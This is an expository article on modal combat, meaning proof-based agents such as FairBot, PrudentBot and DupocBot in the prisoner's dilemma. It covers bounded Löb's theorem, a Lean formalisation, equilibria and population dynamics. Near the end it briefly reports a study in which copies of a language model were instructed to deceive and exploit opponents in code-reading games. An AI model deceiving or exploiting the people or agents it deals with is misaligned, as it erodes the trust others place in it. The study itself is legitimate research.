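TemptedBot exploits CooperateBot, because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. TemptedBot also cooperates with copies of itself. On the chain of worlds, two TemptedBots defect at w0 and cooperate from w1 on, so PA+1 can prove that they cooperate, but PA cannot.

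But TemptedBot cannot cooperate with FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, it does so because a certain proof exists. PA can check that proof, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates, and TemptedBot defects, as it does against CooperateBot. FairBot is unexploitable, so the only possible outcome is mutual defection. The same argument applies to a FairBot with a stronger theory, because PA can check proofs in stronger theories too, although the post suggests that a strong enough theory would let FairBot do better.

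Other modal agents that consider only their own match, called rank-0 agents, have the same problem. Barasz and colleagues proved that none of them can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. The test that Oesterheld and Filan discussed doesn't refer to a third agent, so a modal agent that used only this test and others about its own match would also have rank 0. PrudentBot's check may be crude, but a modal agent needs some test against a third agent to achieve both results.

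*Yet More Modal Combat* raises a practical objection to such tests. An advanced opponent that found DefectBot where it expected PrudentBot might investigate instead of playing. This cannot happen in modal combat, where the check is about an ordinary match between the opponent and DefectBot.

### Opponents against which both agents do badly

No program gets the highest possible payoff against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write a program that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Such a program would have to recognise X's code, which modal agents cannot do, so one might hope that modal combat has a best agent.

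No agent can do as well as possible against both TrollBot and DefectBot. TrollBot cooperates with an agent if it can prove that the agent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise defects. It defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, so they get 0. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot but −1 against DefectBot. To get more than 0 against TrollBot, an agent must cooperate with DefectBot, where it would do better by defecting.

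Barasz and colleagues state more generally that if two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So whichever of the two a player chooses, some opponent defects against it and cooperates with the other. The result does not apply to FairBot and JustBot because they act identically.

Another kind of opponent is willing to cooperate, but only after a delay. For each whole number K there is an agent called WaitFairBot (WFB), with the formula

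WFB(Z) = C ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → Z(WFB) = C),

where □ᴷ stands for K boxes in a row. The sentence ¬□ᴷ⊥ is false below wK and true from there on. WaitFairBot therefore defects at every world up to and including wK. At each later world, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates at all lower worlds from wK on.

Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot if K is large enough. Barasz and colleagues only sketch a proof, but the chain gives a short one:

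1. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. On the chain, X defects against DefectBot at every world from some world wn on. Choose any K that is at least n.
2. X's action at wK depends only on how its opponent acts at lower worlds, against X and against simpler agents. WaitFairBot and DefectBot both defect against everyone at those worlds.
3. X therefore takes the same action at wK against both, and so defects against WaitFairBot there.
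4. At every later world, WaitFairBot's condition includes X's action at wK, so WaitFairBot defects too.

FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot from w1 on, so they fail to cooperate with WaitFairBot for every K ≥ 1. For any particular K, a version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) would succeed, because it cooperates unconditionally up to w(K+1). By then WaitFairBot has started to cooperate, and both continue to do so at all higher worlds. This version is still unexploitable if its theory is sound, but it would fail to cooperate with a WaitFairBot with a larger K.

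Barasz and colleagues reply that PrudentBot may still be "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet. These include agents that act the same whatever others do, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and agents whose actions depend meaningfully on what others will do, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues do not expect agents like TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally, but they leave open whether this reasoning can be made precise.

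The reply is plausible for TrollBot, because a player has no obvious reason to reward a program for cooperating with DefectBot. The reply does not mention WaitFairBot, but a similar argument applies to it. WaitFairBot does not cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot or even a copy of itself, so a player who expects to meet any of these would do better to submit another program.

It is less convincing for F₂, the unexploitable variant of FairBot with two boxes, which a programmer could reasonably submit. FairBot gets two more points than PrudentBot against F₂ and one fewer against CooperateBot. If the two agents do equally well against everyone else, a player who expects to meet F₂ more than half as often as CooperateBot would do better with FairBot.

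## Running the agents with a limited proof search

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so it must stop at some point and take a default action. FairBot still cooperates with copies of itself under such a limit. Whether PrudentBot still cooperates depends on how its programmer limits the DefectBot check.

### FairBot with a proof budget

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the limited version of FairBot DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot:

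```
DupocBot(k)(Z):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "Z cooperates with DupocBot(k)":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

The number k is the proof budget. Only finitely many strings have k symbols or fewer, so DupocBot(k) can test each one and then halt. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable, whatever the budget.

The budget affects whether DupocBot(k) ever cooperates. Even against CooperateBot, it cooperates only if its budget is large enough for a proof that CooperateBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues give a similar example with CupodBot, which defects only if it proves that its opponent defects. Against DefectBot, a budget of 10 characters is too small for that proof, but a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough.

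Two copies of DupocBot(k) defect against each other when k is very small, but cooperate once k is large enough. The cooperation is surprising because each copy seems to need a proof about the other's search, which needs a proof about the first copy's search, and so on until the budget runs out. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this match. All of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. In later talks to a total of about 100 computer science students and faculty, about 95% still predicted defection after five minutes of discussion.

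### Löb's theorem with a budget

Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem concerns a sentence p[k] that mentions the number k. For the case needed here, it reads:

If PA proves that □ₖp[k] → p[k] for every k, then PA proves p[k] for every k above some threshold.

Let p[k] be the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself". If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates. PA can verify this from the code, so the theorem applies, and the two copies cooperate for all large k.

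The proof follows the original proof of Löb's theorem but keeps track of lengths. Choose a smaller budget g(k) that grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k, such as the square of log k. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence L[k] that PA proves equivalent to "if L[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p[k]". For large k, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose L[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that such a proof exists. This second proof is longer than the first but still much shorter than k.
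2. Together, the two proofs yield a proof of p[k] with fewer than k symbols.
3. DupocBot(k) finds that proof and cooperates, so p[k] is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p[k] is true. That is what L[k] asserts, so PA has now proved L[k].
5. Step 4 gives a single proof that covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing that number down, which takes about log k symbols in binary. So L[k] does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
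6. By steps 4 and 5, p[k] is true.

The proof does not retrace either program's search, so there is no regress. Its length grows only about as fast as log k, while the search limit is k, so the proof fits within the limit whenever k is large enough.

Step 1 relies on an assumption about how much longer a proof becomes when PA verifies it. Critch argued that the increase should be roughly proportional for practical theorem provers, and the 2022 paper assumed this. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a bound for one specific system, PA with two added symbols for the actions. Their bound is a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough for the argument because it applies the bound only to very short proofs. The bound is of little use for practical budgets, however, because even ignoring constant factors, the sixteenth power of log₂ k stays below k only once k has 33 digits.

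Nobody knows the smallest budget k at which two copies cooperate. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak logical system and two specific agents, then recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

Search time is a separate obstacle, because trying strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the proof of mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that DupocBot could run on an ordinary computer if it used the search heuristics of existing proof software.

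Critch also proved a version for programs with different code and budgets. It covers agents that cooperate whenever they find a proof that their opponent cooperates, provided they allow longer proofs against opponents with longer code. Any two such agents cooperate with each other once both budgets exceed some threshold. The result does not cover PrudentBot, because PrudentBot can find a proof that CooperateBot cooperates and still defect.

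### The machine-checked version

Proofs that track proof lengths are long and easy to get wrong. The Lean formalisation by Duclaux and colleagues contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. About 96,000 of those lines prove the degree-16 bound. The work took about two months, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every proof, so readers do not have to trust the agents. They still have to check that ten basic definitions, such as those of proof length and of a program's action, match their intended meaning.

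The formalisation also corrected a published mistake. Critch and colleagues describe DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and state that it cooperates with CooperateBot. With a large enough budget, it actually defects against everyone. A short proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the conditional, because its "if" part would be false. DIMCID would then find that proof and defect. Its defection is therefore self-fulfilling, like DupocBot's cooperation, and follows from the bounded form of Löb's theorem.

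Two other Lean projects deal with proof-based agents. *ModalAgents*, by A. M. Berns, formalises the original modal agents with unlimited proof search. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers nine programs with limited search, which form 45 pairs, counting each program paired with itself. An automated pipeline re-proved 40 of the 45 results without human help.

Duclaux and colleagues applied their framework to twelve programs, which form 78 pairs. They settled 69 of these matches. The other nine depend on an open question about the length of proofs, and so do PrudentBot's matches with DupocBot and with itself.

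### What PrudentBot has to prove

In 2016 Critch thought that the other modal agents would probably have limited versions too. By 2022, Critch and colleagues considered it unclear whether existing logic could provide limited versions of all of them, and they listed PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues answered by writing one:

```
PrudentBot(k)(Z):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "Z cooperates with PrudentBot(k)"
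    and a proof of at most k symbols shows "Z defects against DefectBot":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

Both searches use the same logical system and the same budget. When the opponent is DupocBot(k), PrudentBot(k) must prove that DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot. DupocBot(k) does defect, because it looks for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. But to prove this, PrudentBot(k) needs a certificate, which is a proof that this search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails. PrudentBot(k) can find the certificate only if it fits within k symbols.

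Duclaux and colleagues show that a failed search does not always have a certificate that fits within the same budget. Their example is AntiBot, which plays against a copy of itself. AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects in this match. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Suppose that every failed search did have such a certificate.

1. If AntiBot found a proof that it defects, it would cooperate, and the proof would be false. Soundness rules this out, so the search fails and AntiBot defects.
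2. By assumption, a proof of at most k symbols would show that the search fails and that AntiBot therefore defects.
3. That is exactly the proof AntiBot was looking for, so its search would not have failed.

This contradiction shows that some certificates need more than k symbols. It does not show whether the certificate PrudentBot needs is one of them, because that certificate concerns a different sentence.

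Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If a contradiction had a proof slightly shorter than k, a few more lines would turn it into a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and DupocBot(k) would find that proof. So PrudentBot's certificate that DupocBot(k) finds no such proof also proves, with a few extra lines, Con(n) for some n slightly below k.

PA cannot prove that it is consistent for proofs of every length, but it can prove Con(n) for each particular n, because only finitely many proofs need checking. The difficulty is the length of the proof of Con(n). Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, gives a lower bound of nᵉ on the length of the shortest proof, for some fixed e above 0. Pudlák has also shown that the shortest proofs are at most polynomial in n for "a large class of natural theories", as *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*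 (2017) puts it.

These bounds leave the question open. A certificate whose length grew like the square root of k would fit for every large k, but one that grew like k² would not. Increasing k does not guarantee a fit, because the certificate gets longer too. By contrast, the length of a proof of mutual cooperation between DupocBots grows only about as fast as log k.

### The outcomes and the equilibrium

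Duclaux and colleagues worked out PrudentBot(k)'s matches against fourteen programs, including itself, all with the same large budget. In eight matches the outcome does not depend on the open question, and PrudentBot defects in all eight. The other six depend on whether a proof about a failed search fits the budget. PrudentBot's action comes first:

| Opponent | If the required proof does not fit | If it fits |
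|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| EBot | D, C | C, C |
| CupodBot | D, C | D, D |
| DIMDID | D, C | D, D |

DIMDID, the mirror image of CIMCIC, defects if it proves that its own defection implies its opponent's. EBot runs its opponent against other programs and chooses its action from the results.

If the proof does not fit, PrudentBot fails to confirm that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, and so it defects. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it defects too. PrudentBot also defects against a copy of itself, because its own defection against DefectBot likewise comes from a failed search. With the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, the game between these two programs is then:

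| | DupocBot(k) | PrudentBot(k) |
|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot(k)** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **PrudentBot(k)** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Row submits DupocBot and Column submits PrudentBot. If the proof doesn't fit within the search limit, Column can switch to DupocBot and get 2 instead of 0, so the pair is not a Nash equilibrium and therefore not a strong one. If the proof fits, the pair is a strong Nash equilibrium for the same reasons as in the unlimited game.

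If the proof does not fit within the search limit, PrudentBot defects against all fourteen programs. Two PrudentBots would still be an equilibrium among those programs, because neither player could earn more than 0 by switching alone. But both would defect, and the equilibrium would not be strong, because the players could both switch to DupocBot and get 2 each.

PrudentBot would still cooperate with some programs outside this group, such as MirrorBot, which runs its opponent against MirrorBot and copies the result. EBot uses MirrorBot as a test, and in the unfavourable case it would cooperate with PrudentBot only if PrudentBot cooperated with MirrorBot. PrudentBot can easily prove that MirrorBot defects against DefectBot, because MirrorBot only copies DefectBot's action and the proof doesn't depend on a proof search failing. If the rules allow MirrorBot, a player facing PrudentBot can therefore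 submit it and get a payoff of 2, and two PrudentBots are not an equilibrium either.

Two DupocBots cooperate for all large k and are both unexploitable, so they are a strong equilibrium in the running example. The same is true of DupocBot and CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues proved cooperate with each other. Programs with limited proof search can therefore form a strong equilibrium even when their code differs. It is still uncertain whether PrudentBot(k), which also exploits CooperateBot, can be part of one.

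### Choosing the right parameters

Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that "with the right parameters all of our theorems will hold" for agents with limited search. They gave no proof, but the new result does not refute their claim. Their PrudentBot runs the DefectBot check in PA+1, while PrudentBot(k) uses one system for both checks. This makes PrudentBot(k) a limited version of WeakPrudentBot, which defects against FairBot and against itself even with unlimited search.

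Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets there is "no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". In their framework, every program uses the same proof system and the same budget k. A programmer who can change either one can repair the DefectBot check by using a stronger system or a larger budget.

One option is to give the other check a larger budget, K, while the cooperation check keeps the budget k. If Pudlák's polynomial bound covers the system in use, setting K to a large enough polynomial in k leaves room for the certificate. DupocBot(k) must then prove, within its smaller budget, that PrudentBot's longer search succeeds, but it does not have to reproduce the certificate. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that Pudlák's construction works for every n. Applying that single proof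 to a particular k adds only about log k symbols. The bounded form of Löb's theorem should then give mutual cooperation.

The same repair should let PrudentBot cooperate with a copy of itself. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot as soon as its cooperation check fails, so the certificate has to cover only the search with budget k, not the larger search. The budgets do not have to keep growing.

Whether a budget is large enough depends on the opponent's budget. Suppose PrudentBot's budgets are fixed and Row gives DupocBot a much larger budget, m. By Pudlák's lower bound, as m grows, the certificate for a search of length m eventually needs more than K symbols. PrudentBot then defects, and so does DupocBot, so Row could lose the benefits of cooperation by using a more powerful proof search.

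An opponent that searches for proofs in PA+1 could be even harder for PrudentBot to handle, because PrudentBot would need a PA proof that PA+1 has no short contradiction. Pudlák conjectures that theories like PA have no polynomial-length proofs of this kind. If he is right, no polynomial increase in the budget would be enough for every large k.

The other repair is to run the DefectBot check in PA+1, as Barasz and colleagues intended, but with the budget k. A program can search PA+1 proofs of limited length just as it can search PA proofs. The certificate for DupocBot(k) is now short, because the PA+1 proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot rules out any PA proof, of whatever length, that DefectBot cooperates. The same proof therefore covers DupocBot(k) for every k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, so it fits within the budget once k is large. PA can verify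 that it fits, so PrudentBot and DupocBot each cooperate exactly when they find a proof of the other's cooperation, and the bounded form of Löb's theorem applies. Two copies of this PrudentBot cooperate for the same reason. The certificate also stays short if DupocBot has a somewhat larger budget, because its length grows only with the number of digits in that budget.

These arguments are sketches. Duclaux and colleagues analyse neither repair, and neither appears to have a published proof. If the PA+1 version works as sketched, DupocBot and PrudentBot are a strong equilibrium in the running example for every large enough k, whatever the answer to the open question about proof length.

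## Whether players would arrive at the cooperative equilibrium

The game has many equilibria, including FairBot with PrudentBot and DefectBot with DefectBot. Because mutual cooperation is a strong equilibrium in the running example, players who reach it have no reason to leave, alone or together. That does not explain how they would reach it, a problem game theorists call equilibrium selection.

### Choosing without knowing the opponent

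If the rules allow only the four basic agents, a player does not need to predict the opponent's choice, because PrudentBot is the only one that is a best reply to all four. Two cautious players would therefore both submit PrudentBot and get 2 each.

This argument fails when players may submit any modal agent. A result of Barasz and colleagues about agents that act differently against some opponent implies that some agent cooperates with DefectBot and defects against PrudentBot. Against that agent, DefectBot gets 3 and PrudentBot gets 0, so the best choice depends on which opponents a player expects.

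Players might also reason that they both prefer 2 to 0, and so aim for a cooperative equilibrium. Reaching one is easier with FairBot and PrudentBot than with CliqueBots, because any combination of the two leads to mutual cooperation.

### The drift objection

In the online discussion of the 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues, a critic argued that a cooperative population would not stay cooperative. The argument concerns a large population of programs that meet at random, where programs with higher payoffs become more common and new programs occasionally appear by mutation. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot gets 2 from every match, just as the FairBots do. Nothing holds the number of CooperateBots down, so it can rise by chance.

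Suppose CooperateBots make up a share c of the population and FairBots make up the rest. A DefectBot that enters gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from each FairBot, for an average of 3c. Everyone else gets about 2. DefectBot therefore does better than the others when 3c > 2, which means when CooperateBots exceed two thirds of the population. For other payoffs, the threshold is

c > (R − P)/(T − P).

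With the payoffs 10, 2, 1 and 0, it is only one ninth.

The critic concluded that the population would eventually consist of DefectBots, or of other programs that defect against each other, unless a group of CliqueBots arose by chance. CliqueBots defect against every mutant and so keep mutants from spreading.

### What happens after DefectBots appear

The threshold is correct, but for these three programs the conclusion does not follow. Let c, f and d be the shares of CooperateBots, FairBots and DefectBots. Their average payoffs are:

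| Program | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 − 3d |
| FairBot | 2 − 2d |
| DefectBot | 3c |

FairBots earn more than CooperateBots whenever there are any DefectBots, because DefectBots exploit only the CooperateBots. The ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots therefore keeps falling as long as DefectBots are present. DefectBot's payoff exceeds FairBot's by c − 2f, so DefectBots increase relative to FairBots only while CooperateBots are more than twice as common as FairBots. Once the ratio drops below two, DefectBots decline relative to FairBots and eventually die out.

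We can calculate the course of such an invasion with replicator dynamics, a standard model in which each program's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. If 80% of the population are CooperateBots and 20% are FairBots, a handful of DefectBots grows to about 18% of the population and then disappears, leaving about 45% CooperateBots and 55% FairBots. The DefectBots displace only CooperateBots, because the FairBots' payoff exceeds the population average by 2fd and so their share never falls.

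A population of DefectBots is also open to drift. A FairBot gets 0 against a DefectBot, the same as DefectBots get against each other, so FairBots can appear and persist by chance. As soon as two FairBots can meet, they earn more than the DefectBots. By contrast, CooperateBots in a population of FairBots have to grow to two thirds of the population by chance alone before DefectBots can profit.

But replicator dynamics leaves out chance, which the objection relies on. In a small population, the last FairBot might disappear while CooperateBots are common. DefectBots would then take over and stay until new FairBots appeared.

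### How far PrudentBot answers the objection

In a population without DefectBots, PrudentBots make the share of CooperateBots shrink instead of drift, by defecting against them. If PrudentBots have a share p and CooperateBots a share c, the average payoffs are 2 − 3p for CooperateBots, 2 for FairBots and 2 + c for PrudentBots.

PrudentBots and DefectBots both exploit CooperateBots, getting 3 from each, but a PrudentBot also gets 2 from each FairBot and each PrudentBot. If CooperateBots ever exceed two thirds of the population and a few PrudentBots are present, PrudentBots will outgrow DefectBots.

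The critic replied that once the CooperateBots are gone, PrudentBots and FairBots earn the same, so the population can drift back from PrudentBots to FairBots, and CooperateBots can then return. The critic added that PrudentBots fail to punish most other kinds of exploitable program.

Both points are correct. LenientBot, for example, cooperates with PrudentBot but TrollBot exploits it, so LenientBots can spread among PrudentBots as CooperateBots spread among FairBots. However, LenientBot, PrudentBot and TrollBot get the same payoffs against one another as CooperateBot, FairBot and DefectBot do. TrollBots therefore profit once LenientBots exceed two thirds of the population, and then die out as DefectBots do. In these cases, drift leads to periods of exploitation but not to permanent defection.

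### When inspecting the opponent has a cost

FairBot and CooperateBot get the same payoff in a population of FairBots only if searching for proofs doesn't reduce FairBot's payoff. If it does, CooperateBot gets a strictly higher payoff, and CooperateBots spread even without random drift.

An online analysis of modal combat charges each agent a small amount ε for each level of depth. An agent's depth is the number of boxes nested inside one another in its formula, or the depth of the deepest agent it tests its opponent against, whichever is greater. CooperateBot and DefectBot have depth 0 and pay nothing, FairBot pays ε and PrudentBot pays 2ε. With the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1 and a small ε, the best replies among the four agents are:

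| Opponent | Best reply | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | DefectBot | 3 |
| DefectBot | DefectBot | 0 |
| FairBot | CooperateBot | 2 |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | 2 − ε |

FairBot with PrudentBot is no longer an equilibrium, however small the cost. The player who submitted PrudentBot can switch to CooperateBot and save 2ε. The only equilibrium without randomisation is DefectBot with DefectBot, which is now strict because every other agent either incurs a cost or cooperates with DefectBot.

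There is still a nearly cooperative equilibrium in which both players randomise. Each submits CooperateBot with probability ε, PrudentBot with probability ε/3, and FairBot otherwise. If ε is 0.03, that is 3% CooperateBot, 1% PrudentBot and 96% FairBot, and each player averages 1.97. The probabilities balance the costs:

- CooperateBot saves ε compared with FairBot, but gets 3 less whenever it meets PrudentBot.
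- PrudentBot pays ε more than FairBot, but gets 1 more whenever it meets CooperateBot.

DefectBot would average only 0.09 against this mixture.

No other modal agent does better either. To beat the mixture, an agent would need to have a depth of only 1, exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot. On the chain of worlds, CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate with everyone at w0, so any agent treats the two alike at w1. A depth-1 agent's action against CooperateBot is fixed from w1 on. If it exploits CooperateBot, it therefore also defects against FairBot at w1, and FairBot defects against it from w2 on.

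The mixture is not a strong equilibrium, because both players could switch to CooperateBot and each get 2 instead of 2 − ε. The running example has no strong equilibrium once every agent except CooperateBot and DefectBot has a cost. Before costs, a player's average payoff is three times the probability that the opponent cooperates, minus the probability that the player cooperates.

1. Suppose both players pay for inspection. They could instead draw from CooperateBot and DefectBot at random, each cooperating as often as before. Their payoffs before costs would stay the same, and both would save the cost.
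2. Suppose one player pays nothing. That player submits only CooperateBot or DefectBot, neither of which responds to the opponent, so the other player's best reply is DefectBot. The first player's best reply to that is also DefectBot, and two DefectBots are not a strong equilibrium.

Players who leave the mixture together gain only ε each, and two CooperateBots are not an equilibrium. Among the four agents, the other equilibria give both players 0, so the mixture passes the weaker coalition-proof test.

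The cost also makes it harder for FairBots to spread in a population of DefectBots. FairBots with a share f of the population now average 2f − ε, so they grow only if f already exceeds ε/2, or 1.5% when ε is 0.03. Simulations in the same online analysis, which used the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, suggest that most populations don't remain dominated by DefectBots when the cost is small. From almost every starting mixture of the four agents, the population cycled. Most of the time, it consisted almost entirely of FairBots. CooperateBots then became common, PrudentBots spread by exploiting them, and FairBots replaced the PrudentBots. DefectBots remained rare throughout.

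People can also be tempted to submit programs that don't inspect their opponents. In one online tournament for programs that could read each other's code, three entrants submitted CooperateBot and nobody submitted DefectBot. One of the three explained that the discussion beforehand had focused on enforcing mutual cooperation.

### Simulations with a larger set of programs

Duclaux and colleagues tested whether mixed populations reach cooperation when they contain more kinds of program. They used the running example's payoffs, free inspection, and eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot (the version of FairBot with a limited search), CupodBot, EBot and three others that run their opponent's code:

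- TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.
- DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

The game between these programs has infinitely many equilibria, but one can build all of them by averaging from a finite list of "extreme" ones. There are 21 of these, in three groups:

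| Group | Extreme equilibria | Probability that both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. No other program is necessary for full cooperation. In one of the extreme equilibria, each player submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3. This probability of CooperateBot is the threshold from the drift objection, since any higher probability would make DefectBot profitable.

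Duclaux and colleagues then drew 1,000 starting populations at random from all possible mixtures of the eight programs and ran replicator dynamics on each. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. In 955 runs, DupocBot survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Across all runs, DupocBot's final share ranged from 15% to 100%. The three programs cooperate with one another, so none has an advantage once the other five have died out.

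These runs are good evidence that cooperation is easy to reach from a mixed population. They do not test the drift objection, because the model has no mutation and no chance events after the start. A population that settles at 60% CooperateBots stays there, but random drift might push it across the threshold.

Cooperation was slightly less reliable in some variants:

| Variant | Populations that reached full cooperation |
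|---|---|
| Seven programs, without CupodBot | 100% |
| The original eight | 100% |
| Ten programs, with two "trolls" added | 97.5% |
| Twelve programs, with the trolls, CIMCIC and DIMDID added | 100% |
| The original eight, if certain proofs about failed searches fit the budget | 95.9% |

One of the trolls, DupocTrollBot, defects against DupocBot and cooperates with everyone else, including DefectBot. DefectBot therefore gets 3 against it and DupocBot gets 0. In 23 of the 1,000 runs with ten programs, DupocBot became so rare that it hardly ever met a copy of itself, and the population was still at full defection when the simulation ended. Adding CIMCIC solved the problem, because CIMCIC behaves much like DupocBot but the troll does not recognise its code.

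The last variant concerns the open question about proof length. It assumes that DupocBot can prove within its budget that DBot and EBot cooperate with it, while the main simulations assume it cannot. There are then five groups of equilibria instead of three, and 41 of the 1,000 populations were still at full defection at the end.

None of the four sets of programs includes PrudentBot, and including it would change the results. In the partially cooperative equilibrium, each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. PrudentBot would get 3 against CooperateBot, 0 against OBot and either 2 or 3 against EBot, depending on the open question. Its average would be at least 1.83, more than the 1.5 that players get in this equilibrium, so the equilibrium would disappear. The simulations are therefore evidence about FairBot-like programs only among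 the particular programs included, and little evidence of how often players would arrive at the equilibrium of FairBot with PrudentBot.

Cooperation also depends on how much each program knows about its opponent. In a second experiment, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing. A program cooperated if the probability that its opponent was one it would cooperate with reached a fixed level, called its "caution". Transparency ran from 0, where the probabilities carried no information, to 1, where they identified the opponent. With a caution of 0.8 and probabilities based on how the programs behave, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at a transparency of 0.48. Every simulated population reached it at or above that level, and none did below it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These clean thresholds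 hold only if the open question about proof length has the unfavourable answer.

### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had two copies of a language model, Kimi K2, write Python programs that could read each other's code. The programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in each of ten stages, and between stages each copy could study the other's previous program and rewrite its own. Some copies were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

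All three types generally did best against the cooperative type. The deceptive type tried to exploit its opponents most often but did not do much better than they did. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code far less after the first stage. They also became simpler, as the model settled on variants of tit for tat.

This is weak evidence about modal combat, because players can punish each other over ten rounds but not in the one-shot game, and tit for tat needs no access to code. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs, a population of cooperative types was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both other types from every starting mixture.

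## Applying the same test to other games

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, the forum post that names FairBot and PrudentBot as a strong equilibrium, presents such equilibria as an advantage of modal combat. Its main question is whether every game gains a strong equilibrium when players submit modal agents. Matching pennies shows that the answer is no, because the ordinary game has a strong equilibrium and the modal combat version has none.

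### Modal agents with more players and more actions

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent needs only one formula, because it defects whenever it does not cooperate. An agent with three possible actions needs three formulas, and GL must prove that exactly one of them holds. The agent must also know which player it represents, since the players may have different actions and aims. It can look for proofs about what each other player does against it, or would do if a simpler agent took its place. The chain of worlds works as before, and each match still has exactly one outcome.

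### Matching pennies

Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and Player 2 wins if they differ. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so they can't both gain by switching together. Every Nash equilibrium of this game is therefore strong. In the ordinary game, it is an equilibrium for each player to toss a fair coin, because no strategy beats a fair coin more than half the time.

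The coin toss doesn't protect Player 2 in modal combat. Player 2 can use it to choose between an agent that always plays heads and one that always plays tails, but Player 1's agent then reads the code of the one submitted. More complicated agents are harder to predict, but each eventually settles on one action along the chain of worlds. An agent's action depends on finitely many boxed sentences, and each sentence's truth value can change only once going up the chain, so the action changes only finitely many times, whatever the opponent does.

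The post takes advantage of this with an agent called PerseveranceBot. At each world, PerseveranceBot takes the action that would have beaten its opponent's action one world lower. When it represents Player 1, this means copying that action. Suppose Player 2 submits an agent, which we can call MismatchBot, that plays tails if PA proves that its opponent plays heads, and otherwise plays heads:

| World | PerseveranceBot (Player 1) | MismatchBot (Player 2) |
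|---|---|---|
| w0 | heads | tails |
| w1 | tails | tails |
| w2 | tails | heads |
| w3 and above | heads | heads |

MismatchBot settles on heads at w2. PerseveranceBot copies it one world later and wins.

PerseveranceBot is not a modal agent, because its action may never settle. If both players submitted it, they would cycle through the same four combinations of heads and tails forever. It becomes a modal agent if it is modified to respond to its opponent only up to some world wN, and from then on to repeat its reply to what the opponent did at wN. Against MismatchBot, N = 2 is enough. For any finite set of opponents, a programmer can choose an N high enough that all of them have settled by wN, and the resulting agent beats every one.

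Choosing among infinitely many agents does not help either. Each agent's formulas are finite texts, so all the agents fit in a numbered list, and any random choice puts almost all of its probability on finitely many of them. If Player 2 picks the first agent with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and so on, the first ten together have a probability above 99.9%, and Player 1 can submit one agent that beats all ten.

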